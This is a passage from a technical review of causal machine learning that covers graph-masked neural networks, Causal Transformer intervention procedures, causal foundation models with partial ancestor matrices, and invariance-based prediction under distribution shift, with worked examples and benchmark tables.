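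3. Masked cross-attention, in which queries and keys come from different sources, fills each slot from the embeddings of that variable's parents. A small network then processes each slot on its own.
4. The next block repeats the attention step. Its queries come from the slots as they now stand, but its keys and values come from the original embeddings again.

Step 4 keeps a variable's grandparents out of its inputs. In the causal fully connected network, the second layer reads the first layer's hidden units, and the hidden unit for Y already contains information about C. In the Causal Transformer, the slot for S receives the recorded value of Y in every block, not the contents of Y's slot. Adding blocks therefore makes the function of Y more flexible without making C an input.

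All of this requires the mask to set the forbidden attention weights to zero. The published formula for the output of the attention step is

O = softmax(Aᵀ ∘ QKᵀ / √h) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, h is their dimension, and the transpose Aᵀ has a row for each slot and a column for each source. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Multiplying by the mask gives a forbidden link a score of 0, and since e⁰ = 1, the link still receives weight.

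Suppose the slot for S gives its parent Y a score of 2. The masked scores for C, Y and S are then 0, 2 and 0, and Y receives e²/(e² + 2), or 79% of the weight. The other 21% goes to the forbidden inputs, C and S itself. If the score for Y were −2, they would receive 94%. The slot for C, which has no parents, would spread its weight equally over all three variables. Training would worsen the leak, because a slot that receives its own target as input can easily use it to reduce its error.

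The standard remedy is to replace the scores of forbidden links with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so these links get no weight, whereas a finite penalty would only discourage them. A variable without parents needs special treatment because all its scores are minus infinity and the softmax would divide 0 by 0. Setting its attention output to zero leaves its slot with only the learned query, which is enough to produce a constant prediction.

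The paper's proof that the Causal Transformer respects the graph assumes that non-parents have attention weights of zero, and cites the formula above as enforcing this. The later steps follow from the assumption, but the formula as written does not satisfy it. The published results suggest that the code does give non-parents zero weight. In a simulation where the outcome's noise had variance 1, the Causal Transformer with the correct graph had a mean squared error of 1.004. A predictor that uses only the parents cannot do better than 1, whereas one with access to the outcome itself should have come close to 0.

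### Computing an intervention

A trained network of either kind predicts each variable from recorded values, so an analyst who changes one value must carry the change through the graph. Vowels and colleagues do this one variable at a time:

1. Copy the dataset and overwrite the variable to be set, for everyone.
2. List its descendants in causal order.
3. Run the network on the current data, and overwrite the first descendant with its prediction.
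4. Repeat for the next descendant, using the updated data, until none remain.

A network that has learned the running example correctly predicts Y by C and S by Y. To compute the effect of do(C = 3) for a patient with C = 0, Y = 1 and S = 2, the analyst sets C to 3 and runs the network. It returns 3 for Y but 1 for S, because the input still contains the old value of Y. After the analyst changes Y to 3, a second run returns 3 for S, the correct mean. The paper's supplement proves that each prediction depends only on the input values of the variable's parents, so one pass reaches only the children of the variable that was set, and the repeated procedure is necessary for everything further downstream. The supplement also describes the effects of an intervention as travelling downstream in a single pass, which is inconsistent with its proof.

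To estimate an average treatment effect, the analyst runs the procedure once with the treatment on and once with it off, then averages the difference in outcome. Variables that are not descendants of the treatment keep their recorded values in both runs, which adjusts for recorded confounders such as age.

The procedure can give wrong estimates when a mechanism is nonlinear. A network trained on squared error predicts means, and applying a nonlinear rule to the mean input does not generally give the mean output. Suppose a doctor refers every patient whose disease severity Y exceeds 1, with Y = C + Gaussian noise of variance 1 as before. Raising C from 0 to 2 raises the share of patients referred from 16% to 84%, an effect of 68 percentage points. The recursive procedure replaces Y with its mean, which rises from 0 to 2, so it estimates that referrals rise from 0% to 100%, an effect of 100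 points. Flows can avoid this error by drawing many values of the noise and computing the outcome for each. They can also recover the noise for one patient and hold it fixed to estimate what would have happened to that patient under a different exposure.

Errors can also compound along a chain, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Suppose each variable in a chain of ten rises by 1 when the previous one rises by 1, but the network has learned a rise of 0.95 at each link. It then estimates the first variable's effect on the last as 0.95⁹ = 0.63 instead of 1, an error of 37%. Javaloy and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that train a separate network for each variable. The Causal Transformer is a single network, but it still computes interventions link by link.

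Vowels and colleagues suggest removing unneeded intermediate variables. To estimate the effect of exposure on the questionnaire score, one could drop Y and predict S directly from C. This reduces systematic errors like the one above but can increase random error. If the ten-variable chain is linear, and its first variable and all its noise terms have variance 1, estimating the nine slopes from n patients and multiplying them gives an estimate with a variance of about 2.8/n. Regressing the last variable directly on the first gives a variance of 9/n, because the noise from all nine links accumulates in the last variable. Intermediate variables are therefore worth keeping when the network fits each link well.

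Vowels and colleagues used survey data from 895 British adults to estimate how attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to others, affected depression during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a fearful rather than a secure style, the Causal Transformer estimated an effect of 0.01 (standard error 0.02), while targeted learning, a specialised statistical method, gave 0.05 (standard error 0.01). They consider the results reasonably close, though only the second is clearly different from zero. They suggest that loneliness, an intermediate variable in their graph, may have added to the uncertainty. The true effect is unknown, so it is unclear from this comparison which estimate is better.

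### Results on Twins and Jobs

Two standard benchmarks, Twins and Jobs, allow a comparison with methods designed for estimating treatment effects. Twins contains records of twin births in the United States from 1989 to 1991. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death within a year. Each pair supplies both outcomes, so the true average effect is known. Jobs combines 445 people from a randomised trial of a training programme with 2,490 people from a separate survey. The measures for Jobs are policy risk, which is 1 minus the average outcome if treatment were assigned using the model, and the error in the estimated average effect on those who were treated. All figures in the table are for data outside the training set, and lower is better.

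| Method | Twins: error in average effect | Jobs: policy risk | Jobs: error in effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 0.0133 | 0.27 | 0.086 |
| Causal fully connected network | 0.0102 | 0.26 | 0.084 |
| GANITE (adversarial networks) | 0.0089 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| CFR-Wass (counterfactual regression) | 0.0284 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BART (sums of regression trees) | 0.1265 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
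| Causal forest | 0.0335 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| CEVAE (autoencoder) | not reported | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| TVAE (autoencoder) | not reported | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary transformer, no graph | 0.0072 | 0.25 | 0.081 |
| Random forest, no graph | 0.0084 | 0.25 | 0.091 |

Vowels and colleagues describe their two networks as comparable with the specialised methods. That is fair for Twins, where both networks beat three of the four specialised methods that have results. On Jobs, though, the Causal Transformer has the highest policy risk in the table, and both networks estimate the effect on the treated much less accurately than the two autoencoders. The two networks were not tuned, which puts them at some disadvantage. But the random forest and the ordinary transformer were not tuned either, and both did better than the two graph-constrained networks on Twins and had slightly lower policy risk on Jobs.

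A graph can do little to help on these benchmarks, because their only causal assumption is that every recorded feature may influence both treatment and outcome. All the other variables are then parents of the outcome, so the mask hides none of them when the model predicts it, and the Causal Transformer works much like an ordinary one. On a third benchmark of this type, from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Challenge, the Causal Transformer's error in estimating individual effects was 4.26, against 1.79 for a random forest. Vowels and colleagues themselves doubt that such datasets reveal the important differences between methods, and recommend benchmarks in which choosing the right variables is part of the task.

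## Partial knowledge and soft preferences

A mask can only block or allow a link, but a partial ancestor matrix also has entries for "unknown". An analyst who turns the matrix into a mask must either block the unknown links, which assumes more than the analyst knows, or allow them, which treats a link nobody has considered the same as one every expert accepts. A soft preference avoids this choice because it makes the network less likely to use a link without ruling it out, and its strength can vary from link to link.

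### Preferences that data can override

Suppose an analyst fits S = aY + bC to data from n people in the running example and believes that exposure has no direct effect on the questionnaire score. A hard constraint sets b to 0. A soft preference adds a penalty λb² to the sum of squared errors. Half the variance of C remains once Y is known, so the penalty multiplies the fitted b by about n/(n + 2λ). With λ = 50, the penalty halves b at n = 100 and reduces it by only 1% at n = 10,000.

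If the analyst is right, the penalty helps when data are scarce, cutting the typical error in b from 0.14 to 0.07 at n = 100. If the true value of b is 0.5, the hard constraint is off by 0.5 at any sample size, while the penalty is off by 0.25 on average at n = 100 and by 0.005 at n = 10,000.

Wilson argues for soft preferences in general. He considers hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a model should be able to represent any solution that could describe the data. In his experiments on three problems, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on high powers matched or beat both an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial and a degree-2 polynomial at every dataset size. He also cites work on residual pathway priors, which turn a hard constraint on a network into a preference. For molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a preference for rotational symmetry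 worked about as well as built-in symmetry. The preference did much better where the data had only an approximate symmetry or none.

In all these cases, an analyst can learn from the data whether the preference is right, and the same is true of a missing link, such as the one from C to S. But the data can't settle the direction of an arrow when graphs with either direction fit equally well. An analyst who starts with odds of nine to one that C causes Y, and not the reverse, may still have those odds after seeing data from a million patients. A preference about direction can therefore have almost the same effect as a hard constraint, so Wilson's argument applies to only part of what a causal graph contains.

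### Causal foundation models

A causal foundation model averages over many possible graphs instead of committing to one. It is a transformer that researchers train once, on simulated data, and then apply to new tables without retraining. The main type is the prior-data fitted network. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model ψ, with its graph, mechanisms and noise.
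2. Generate an observational dataset D from it.
3. Choose a treatment T and an outcome Y, set T to some value t, and generate new cases under this intervention.
4. Give the network D, t and the other features x of a new case, and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the true outcome y.

The network never receives ψ itself. The best it can do is to approximate

P(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ P(y | do(t), x, ψ) · P(ψ | D) dψ.

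This formula weights each causal model's prediction by how plausible the model is given the data. Graphs that fit badly get little weight. Among graphs that fit equally well, those the simulator produces more often get more weight, so the simulator is itself an inductive bias. Reuter and colleagues' simulator draws graphs of 2 to 52 variables and uses small random neural networks and decision trees as mechanisms. Training each of their networks on 1.6 million simulated datasets took about two days on a single graphics processor.

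Existing models differ mainly in what their simulators can produce, as Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*. Do-PFN's simulator allows almost any graph, while CausalPFN's produces only data in which the recorded features account for all confounding. CausalPFN's estimates are therefore valid only where that assumption holds. An analyst with different knowledge would have to train a new model. Reuter and colleagues instead make the partial ancestor matrix an input, so one network can use whatever each analyst knows.

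In their two-variable example, Y = 0.25T + Gaussian noise, the network gave equal weight to the predictions for the two causal directions until it received the correct direction. If T causes Y, setting T to 4 moves the mean of Y to 1. If Y causes T, the intervention cuts the arrow into T and the mean of Y stays at 0. The mean of the mixture is therefore 0.5, which implies an effect half as large as the true one.

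That is a reasonable hedge because the squared distance between 0.5 and the correct mean is 0.25 whichever direction holds, whereas picking a direction at random gives 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. When Reuter and colleagues supply the wrong direction, the network predicts no effect, and nothing in the data contradicts that prediction.

The equal weights come from the simulator. A simulator that produced T → Y twice as often as Y → T would give a mean of 0.67 on the same data. A model can instead report the range of effects that the data allow. If the two graphs above were the only candidates, the range for the mean of Y would be 0 to 1. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a prior-data fitted network for reporting such ranges, with a simulator that covers every structural causal model whose observed variables are discrete.

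### Three ways to supply the matrix

The transformer of Reuter and colleagues alternates between attention across the rows of a table and attention across its variables. Their soft attention bias changes the second kind. The score that determines how much variable i draws on variable j becomes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ,

where qᵢ is the query of variable i, kⱼ is the key of variable j and d is their dimension. Bᵢⱼ is +β₁ if j is a known cause of i, −β₂ if j is known not to be a cause, and 0 if the matrix says "unknown". The network learns separate values of β₁ and β₂ for each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) in each layer, so training determines how strongly the matrix counts. The published formula adds B after the softmax, but the accompanying text refers to logits, the scores before it, and only that version makes sense for the hard mask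 below.

Suppose β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and the network is processing Y in the running example. C is a known cause, S is a known non-cause, and the design treats every variable as its own ancestor. If the three original scores are equal, S gets 6% of the attention instead of a third. If the original score for S is 3 higher than the other two, S gets 58% despite the penalty.

Hard masking replaces −β₂ with minus infinity, so a known non-cause gets no attention. Known causes and unknown variables are then treated the same. Masking can discard useful information, because the network's task is not the same as computing a mechanism. For example, the score S does not cause Y, but it is evidence about Y. If a doctor sets C to c and then observes a score s, the best prediction for Y is (c + s)/2, with an error variance of 1/2, compared with 1 without s.

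Information can also bypass the mask, because the network adds a summary of the whole row to every feature's representation before applying attention. The value of S can therefore reach Y through the representation of C, so hard masking is not a hard constraint in this model the way it is in the masked networks above.

The third method uses a graph convolutional network, a small network that passes information along the links of a graph. It starts with a vector for each variable that marks it as feature, treatment or outcome, and combines these vectors according to the ancestor matrix. The result, Z, rescales and shifts the variable's internal representation X in every layer:

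X′ = γ(Z) ∘ normalised(X) + δ(Z),

where γ and δ are learned functions. Each variable thus carries information about its place in the whole graph. No link is blocked, and Reuter and colleagues can combine this method with the soft attention bias.

### Results on simulated data

Reuter and colleagues first compared the methods on 30,000 datasets with linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise, where data alone often cannot reveal the causal direction. The treatment caused the outcome in a third of the datasets, the outcome caused the treatment in another third, and neither caused the other in the rest. Every method did better overall than an identical network without graph information. The soft attention bias did best, with or without the graph convolutional network. Hard masking improved results less, and with ancestor matrices it failed badly on graphs of 50 variables. Supplying only ancestors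 worked about as well as supplying the exact arrows.

The gains were statistically clear but small. They were also small on data from the more complex simulator, probably because setting the treatment in these simulated systems usually gives about the same outcomes as observing it. When Reuter and colleagues sorted the datasets by how much these outcomes differed, the graph reduced squared error noticeably only in the 20% of datasets with the largest difference. An average over random graphs may therefore understate how much the graph helps in a study with strong confounding.

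To prepare the network for partial knowledge, they hid a random share of the matrix entries in each training dataset. This network performed about as well as networks trained only with full matrices or only without any, although the one trained only with full matrices predicted the whole distribution of outcomes somewhat better. Accuracy fell steadily as they hid more entries. With every entry hidden, the squared error on complex data no longer differed significantly from that of a network with no graph input. Accuracy fell much faster when they reversed the sign of entries than when they hid them, so an analyst who is unsure of an entry does better to leave it at 0.

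### Results on semi-synthetic data

The RealCause benchmark takes its features from real studies and simulates treatments and outcomes, so the true effects are known. By design, the recorded features account for all confounding. Reuter and colleagues encoded this knowledge by marking the treatment as a cause of the outcome and every feature as a cause of both, while leaving the relations among the features unknown.

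The table shows the error in the estimated average treatment effect as a fraction of the true effect, so a method that always estimated zero effect would score 1.

| Dataset | No graph information | Partial ancestor matrix | CausalPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infant health programme) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ACIC (data analysis competition) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CPS (US population survey) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
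| PSID (US income survey) | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| PSID, balanced | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The matrix reduced the error on every dataset except the original PSID, which has 141 treated people and 2,266 untreated ones. Neither estimate on PSID is useful, since one is barely better than assuming no effect and the other is worse. The error in individual effects, measured separately, fell by about 1%. When Reuter and colleagues kept only 500 of the untreated people, the matrix helped about as much as it did on CPS.

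CausalPFN, which receives no graph, did far better on all five. Reuter and colleagues attribute this to its simulator, which generates treatments and outcomes in much the same way as RealCause does. On data from their own simulator, their model was slightly ahead of CausalPFN when adjusting for all the features was valid, and much further ahead when it was not. A simulator that builds in an assumption can thus help more than a graph supplied later, provided the assumption is true of the data.

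### A model that runs with or without the graph

In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) let the network's predictions draw on a supplied graph through attention, without biasing or masking any link between variables. The graph can also mark pairs of variables that share a hidden confounder. During training they withheld the graph half the time by filling its matrices with zeros. A zero also means "no arrow", so unlike the partial ancestor matrix, this format cannot mark a single relation as unknown, and the analyst must supply either a complete graph or none.

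The model, TabPFN-CFM, handles three kinds of query. For an observational query, it predicts the outcome under the treatment a person actually had. For an interventional query, it predicts the outcome if we set the treatment to its other value. A counterfactual query is the same as an interventional one, except that the model also receives the person's actual outcome, which gives information about the noise. In the running example, someone with C = 0 and Y = 1 has a noise term of 1, so with C = 3 their Y would have been 4.

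Zhu and colleagues tested the model on two real datasets and on 500 simulated systems with a type of mechanism absent from its training data. DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, supplied the counterfactual outcomes for the real data. The table shows mean squared error without and with the graph.

| Data | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar simulated systems | 0.537 → 0.538 | 0.765 → 0.739 | 0.607 → 0.572 |
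| Amazon sales | 0.013 → 0.012 | 0.455 → 0.463 | 0.505 → 0.502 |
| Law school admissions | 0.873 → 0.872 | 0.904 → 0.896 | 0.124 → 0.145 |

On the simulated systems, giving TabPFN-CFM the graph reduced interventional error by 3% and counterfactual error by 6%, but left observational error unchanged. Zhu and colleagues explain that causal direction does not affect observational predictions. A graph also rules out links, which could in principle help when data are scarce, but it did not, even with only 32 rows. The graph also mattered less than the choice of model. Even without a graph, TabPFN-CFM clearly outperformed the best competing method, which had an interventional error of 0.885.

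The graph helped less on real data. On the Amazon data, it made interventional predictions slightly worse and counterfactual ones slightly better. On the law school data, it raised counterfactual error by 17%. Knowing a person's actual outcome mattered far more in the law school data than knowing the graph, and reduced the error from about 0.9 to below 0.15.

TabPFN-CFM also predicts the graph from the data. Zhu and colleagues score these predictions by the chance that a real link gets a higher probability than an absent one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the unfamiliar systems, with 1,024 rows of data, the model scored 0.889 for arrows, 0.902 for ancestors and 0.828 for hidden confounding. The best scores among five other methods were 0.685, 0.654 and 0.563. The lead in plain accuracy for arrows is much smaller, 91% against 89%, because most pairs of variables have no arrow and a method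 can be right about those pairs by always predicting none.

The model also did much better than the other methods on the law school data, scoring 0.886 for predicting arrows against 0.671 for the next best method. On the Amazon data, it roughly matched AVICI, an earlier neural network for learning graphs, at predicting arrows (0.708 against 0.698) but did clearly worse at predicting ancestors (0.701 against 0.872).

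Predicting ancestors directly worked much better than deriving them from the predicted arrows. The derived ancestors scored only 0.693 on the unfamiliar systems. One possible reason, as the two-variable example suggests, is that separate probabilities for each arrow cannot represent that exactly one of the two is real. If T → Y and Y → T each have a probability of one half, drawing them independently gives both arrows a quarter of the time and neither arrow another quarter.

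### When the right graph makes a prediction worse

Zhu and colleagues prove that including the graph "can only improve" the model's posterior, meaning its beliefs after seeing the data. Let p₀ be the ideal prediction from the data alone and p_G the ideal prediction from the data and the graph. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. Averaged over outcomes drawn from p_G, the graph changes the loss by

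−KL(p_G ‖ p₀) ≤ 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Averaging over datasets and graphs from the simulator therefore cannot produce a positive number either. A similar argument applies to mean squared error, so the law school result does not depend on which of the two measures Zhu and colleagues chose.

If the right graph already has weight w given the data, then p₀ is at least w · p_G everywhere, so the average gain from learning the graph is at most log(1/w), which shrinks as w grows. In the two-variable example, w is 1/2, so the gain is at most log 2, or about 0.69.

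The proof concerns an average, so a correct graph can still make a particular estimate worse. Suppose T causes Y with a true effect of 0.25, but a small sample happens to show a slope of 0.6. A model given the causal direction predicts an effect of about 0.6, while a model without it halves the slope to 0.3, which is closer to the true effect.

The graph must also be correct, because a wrong entry can hurt more than a correct one helps. Suppose T causes Y, T has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.1, and T is set to 4. Giving an ideal model the correct direction lowers its average loss by about 0.5 compared with giving it no direction. Giving it the wrong direction raises the loss by about 2.6. An analyst with doubts is therefore often better off leaving the entry unknown.

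Finally, p₀ and p_G are the predictions of an ideal learner, which a trained network only approximates. Danisman and colleagues tested the published network of Reuter and colleagues on new data from its own simulator. The network's 95% intervals contained the true outcome only 87% to 88% of the time. For a version they retrained for yes-or-no treatments, the figure was 84% to 86%. Zhu and colleagues found that adding dummy columns to a table improved TabPFN-CFM's predictions, although an ideal learner would gain nothing from them.

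A wrong graph is unlikely to explain the law school result, because DoWhy generates counterfactuals from a model fitted to a given graph. The remaining explanations are the imperfect network, a mismatch between the simulator and real data, and chance variation in a single dataset. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error, so the result cannot distinguish among them. The matrix was also correct by construction for PSID, but the shortage of treated people is an obvious possible cause of the increase there.

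A test on the Twins data suggests more strongly that the network can cause the problem. Danisman and colleagues predicted one twin's outcome from the other's. With ten features, supplying ancestor information to the network of Reuter and colleagues raised the squared error from 0.202 to 0.222. Because that network predicts the outcome under each treatment separately, Danisman and colleagues had to assume a correlation between the two outcomes, and they averaged the error over a range of correlations. When they retrained the network to predict both outcomes together, the error fell to 0.116 without ancestor information and 0.115 with it, so this kind of information no longer raised the error.

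## The argument that causal predictors survive distribution shift

In the running example, a model that predicts disease severity Y from both exposure C and questionnaire score S has half the squared error of a model that uses C alone, as long as new patients resemble the training patients. The usual reason for giving up that advantage is that another hospital may word its questionnaire differently, while exposure presumably causes the disease in the same way everywhere. A theorem turns this intuition into a guarantee about the worst case. It has four premises:

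1. Environments differ by interventions. A new environment changes some mechanisms and leaves the others as they were.
2. The target's own mechanism never changes.
3. The data include all the target's parents, and no hidden confounder influences both them and the target.
4. The interventions can be arbitrarily large and can affect every variable except the target.

Under these premises, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the causal predictor. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a more general version for any set of features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment.

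### Where each premise enters

Suppose that Y = f(parents) + noise. Under premises 1 and 2, f and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. Under premise 3, the noise is independent of the parents, so an ordinary regression of Y on its parents learns f. The prediction f(parents) then differs from Y only by the noise, so its mean squared error is the noise variance in every environment.

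The other half of the proof compares the causal predictor with any other predictor. Premise 4 guarantees that for every environment there is a second one where the parents and the target have the same joint distribution but every other feature is random noise. The causal predictor has the same error in both. The other predictor gains nothing from its extra features in the second environment, so it cannot do better there than the causal predictor. Its worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's.

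Premise 4 is stronger than necessary. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that one environment is enough if it makes the features independent of the noise in the target. For linear predictors, offsets of unlimited size in every direction are also enough, because any weights other than the causal ones then lead to unlimited error.

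The causal predictor's error is constant only if the noise has the same spread at every value of the parents. If severity varies more among heavily exposed people, the error will be larger in a hospital that treats more of them. *GRIT* (2025) separates this change in error, which occurs even when a predictor uses only stable features, from the change that unstable features cause. The comparison with other predictors still holds because it involves two environments with the same exposures.

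### The running example under five changes

The causal predictor is C, and the all-feature predictor that best fits the training data is (C + S)/2. The error of the all-feature predictor, Y − (C + S)/2, is half the noise in Y minus half the noise in S, which has variance 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The table shows the mean squared error of both predictors, trained once and then applied after various changes.

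| Change in the new environment | Causal predictor | All-feature predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exposures rise, fall or spread out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every score is offset by d | 1 | 0.5 + d²/4 |
| Independent noise with the same variance (3) replaces S | 1 | 2.0 |
| The questionnaire is scored in reverse (S = −Y + noise) | 1 | 3.5 |
| A treatment lowers severity by m at every exposure | 1 + m² | 0.5 + m²/4 |

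When noise replaces S, the all-feature predictor's error consists of C/2 (variance 1/4), the noise in Y (variance 1) and S/2 (variance 3/4). An offset is less harmful, and the all-feature predictor remains more accurate until d reaches √2 (about 1.41), or 0.8 standard deviations of the score.

Premise 2 fails in the last row, where the all-feature predictor is better at every m. Exposure carries no information about the new treatment, but the questionnaire does, because treated patients report milder symptoms. With m = 2, the all-feature predictor has an error of 1.5, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. The guarantee therefore covers changes in how hospitals measure symptoms, but not changes in the disease.

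An analyst may also care more about the average hospital than the worst one. Suppose S = gY + noise, where the slope g averages 1 but varies between hospitals with variance v. The average error of (C + S)/2 is then 0.5 + v/2, so the causal predictor is better on average only if v exceeds 1. If g is normally distributed, it would then be negative in about one hospital in six or more. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove similarly that, once the slopes vary enough between environments, a model trained on pooled data does worse on average than one restricted to the stable features.

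### Hidden confounders and unfamiliar exposures

Failures of premise 3 are harder to notice. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with a hidden variable H that influences both Y and its only observed parent X:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A could stand for two hospitals, with the value 1 in one and −1 in the other. H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but people with a high X also tend to have a high H, so a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1.67. A network masked to use only the parents of Y would learn this slope too. If an intervention gives X a mean of t while H still influences it, the error is 3.2 + 0.44t² with a slope of 1.67 and 5 at every t with a slope of 1. The regression slope is better up to t = 2 and worse beyond it. Under hidden confounding, the guarantee requires a model that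 uses only the parents of Y and also has the true causal effect.

Comparing the two hospitals recovers this effect. H has the same distribution in both, so A alone accounts for the differences in mean X and mean Y, which are both 2. Dividing the difference in Y by the difference in X gives the slope of 1. A is an instrumental variable here because it influences Y only through X and is unrelated to the hidden confounder H.

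Even predicting with the true causal effect protects only against changes to X. If the mean of H shifts by t instead, the error is 5 + 4t² with the causal slope and 3.2 + 1.8t² with the regression slope. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also found, in a similar system, that the causal effect did worse than least squares at every size of shift.

The theorem also assumes that f is known everywhere, although the training data can determine it only within the range they cover. If exposures in the training hospitals run from 0 to 2, a straight line and a curve that levels off above 2 can fit the data equally well but predict different outcomes for a hospital with exposures of 5. Christiansen and colleagues show that a guarantee beyond the training range requires a family of functions whose values inside the range determine their values outside it. Straight lines have this property but flexible neural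 networks do not, so a correct mask does not make a network reliable at exposures outside the training range.

An analyst also cannot check in advance that the chosen relation will hold in a new environment. Training data from several hospitals can show that it holds in all of them, and some methods search for such relations automatically. But the analyst must still assume that it holds in an unseen hospital, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

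### Effects that stay stable

Premise 4 allows every effect of the target to become noise. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which one effect cannot. The target Y has ten binary causes. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden variable flips the value of Y 20% of the time. A feature W records whether the flip occurred, with an error rate that differs between environments. Another feature, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W the other 10%, in every environment. The table shows how often three predictors are wrong.

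| Predictor | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The equations imply slightly different figures (1%, 2% and 50% in the first row, and 4.5%, 5% and 5% in the last), but the order is the same. The predictor that uses W is almost perfect in training and no better than guessing in the new environment, where W is now a coin flip. The causal predictor's error is stable, as the theorem guarantees, but high, because the causes contain no information about the flips.

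Z does better because it is wrong only when it copies W and W differs from Y. This can happen at most 10% of the time, whatever happens to W and the causes. The first three premises hold here, but the fourth fails. If some environment could also turn Z into a coin flip, Z's error would be 50% and the causes would again be the safest choice.

An analyst who knows the graph and which mechanisms shift can work out which features are safe. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the rule for graphs without hidden confounders, which is to remove every child of the target whose mechanism shifts, along with all descendants of those children, and keep everything else. The remaining features are called the stable blanket. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two populations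 with different skin tones. The rule removes a symptom that depends on skin tone but keeps one whose mechanism is unchanged, which may improve the prediction. In the running example, the rule keeps both C and S if the questionnaire is unchanged, and only C otherwise. The causal predictor therefore suits analysts who suspect that the mechanism behind every effect may shift. On real tabular data, models trained on all features often beat it.

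Some predictors also try to use stable mechanisms further downstream. Suppose a nurse rates each patient by a fixed rule based on severity and the questionnaire score S, while the questionnaire changes between hospitals. The stable blanket excludes the rating because the rating is a descendant of S. A predictor could use the rating by treating S as if somebody had set it from outside. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, prove that using all stable information in this way gives the smallest worst-case error among such predictors if the target has no direct arrow to any descendant of its shifting children. Here severity does have an arrow to the rating, and they prove that for this graph the worst-case error can be larger with the rating than without it.

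### Bounding the damage

Jalaldoust and colleagues also calculate how badly a given predictor could do in a new environment, a problem they call partial transportability. The analyst supplies a causal graph and marks the mechanisms that may differ between environments. The method then searches for the set of structural causal models under which the predictor has the highest error, considering only sets that fit the graph, reproduce the training data and keep the unmarked mechanisms the same across environments. That error is an upper bound on the predictor's error in the new environment, provided the graph and the marks are right, the training data are plentiful and the search succeeds.

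When variables are discrete, the possible mechanisms can be listed. If one yes-or-no variable causes another, each person's mechanism is one of four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the cause or reverse it. A model then only has to assign probabilities to these functions, taking account of any hidden confounding. For larger problems, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and environments with the same mechanism use the same weights for it.

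In the example with ten causes, this search found a worst-case error of about 90% for the predictor that uses W and 5% for the one that uses Z. The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic, since the equations allow an error of up to 10% if W always differs from Y, but even 10% is half the causal predictor's error.

A further algorithm trains on these worst cases. It finds the worst environment for the current predictor, generates data from it, retrains the predictor to reduce its largest error over all the environments generated so far, and repeats. In the same example, it arrived at Z alone. Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the same as for a classifier that saw only grey images, compared with 95% for ordinary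 training and 65% for invariant risk minimization, which looks for a stable relation without a graph. They point out that the comparison is not direct, because only their method received the graph.

### Anchor regression as a dial

Unlimited shifts are often unrealistic. Suppose that offsets in the questionnaire score never exceed d in either direction. The best linear predictor then has the form (1 − b)C + bS, and its worst-case error is

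(1 − b)² + b²(1 + d²).

The worst-case error is smallest at b = 1/(2 + d²), where it equals (1 + d²)/(2 + d²). With no offset (d = 0), b is 1/2, which gives the all-feature predictor. As d grows, b approaches 0 but never reaches it, so some weight on S is better than none for any finite d. At d = 1.41, where the two original predictors both have a worst-case error of 1, the best compromise is 0.75C + 0.25S, which has a worst-case error of 0.75.

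Anchor regression finds such compromises from data on several environments. In the notation of Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, it minimises

Σ wₑσₑ² + γ Σ wₑμₑ²,

where wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, and μₑ and σₑ² are the mean and variance of the prediction errors there. A predictor that relies on an offset feature will be systematically too high in some environments and too low in others, and the second sum penalises this. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, the whole expression equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions seen in training, up to a size proportional to √γ.

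Suppose the training data come equally from two hospitals, one where scores are 1 too high and one where they are 1 too low. Anchor regression then gives S a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and is optimal for offsets of up to √γ. The table shows the resulting errors in a new hospital.

| γ | Weight on S | No offset | Offset 1 | Offset 3 | Offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
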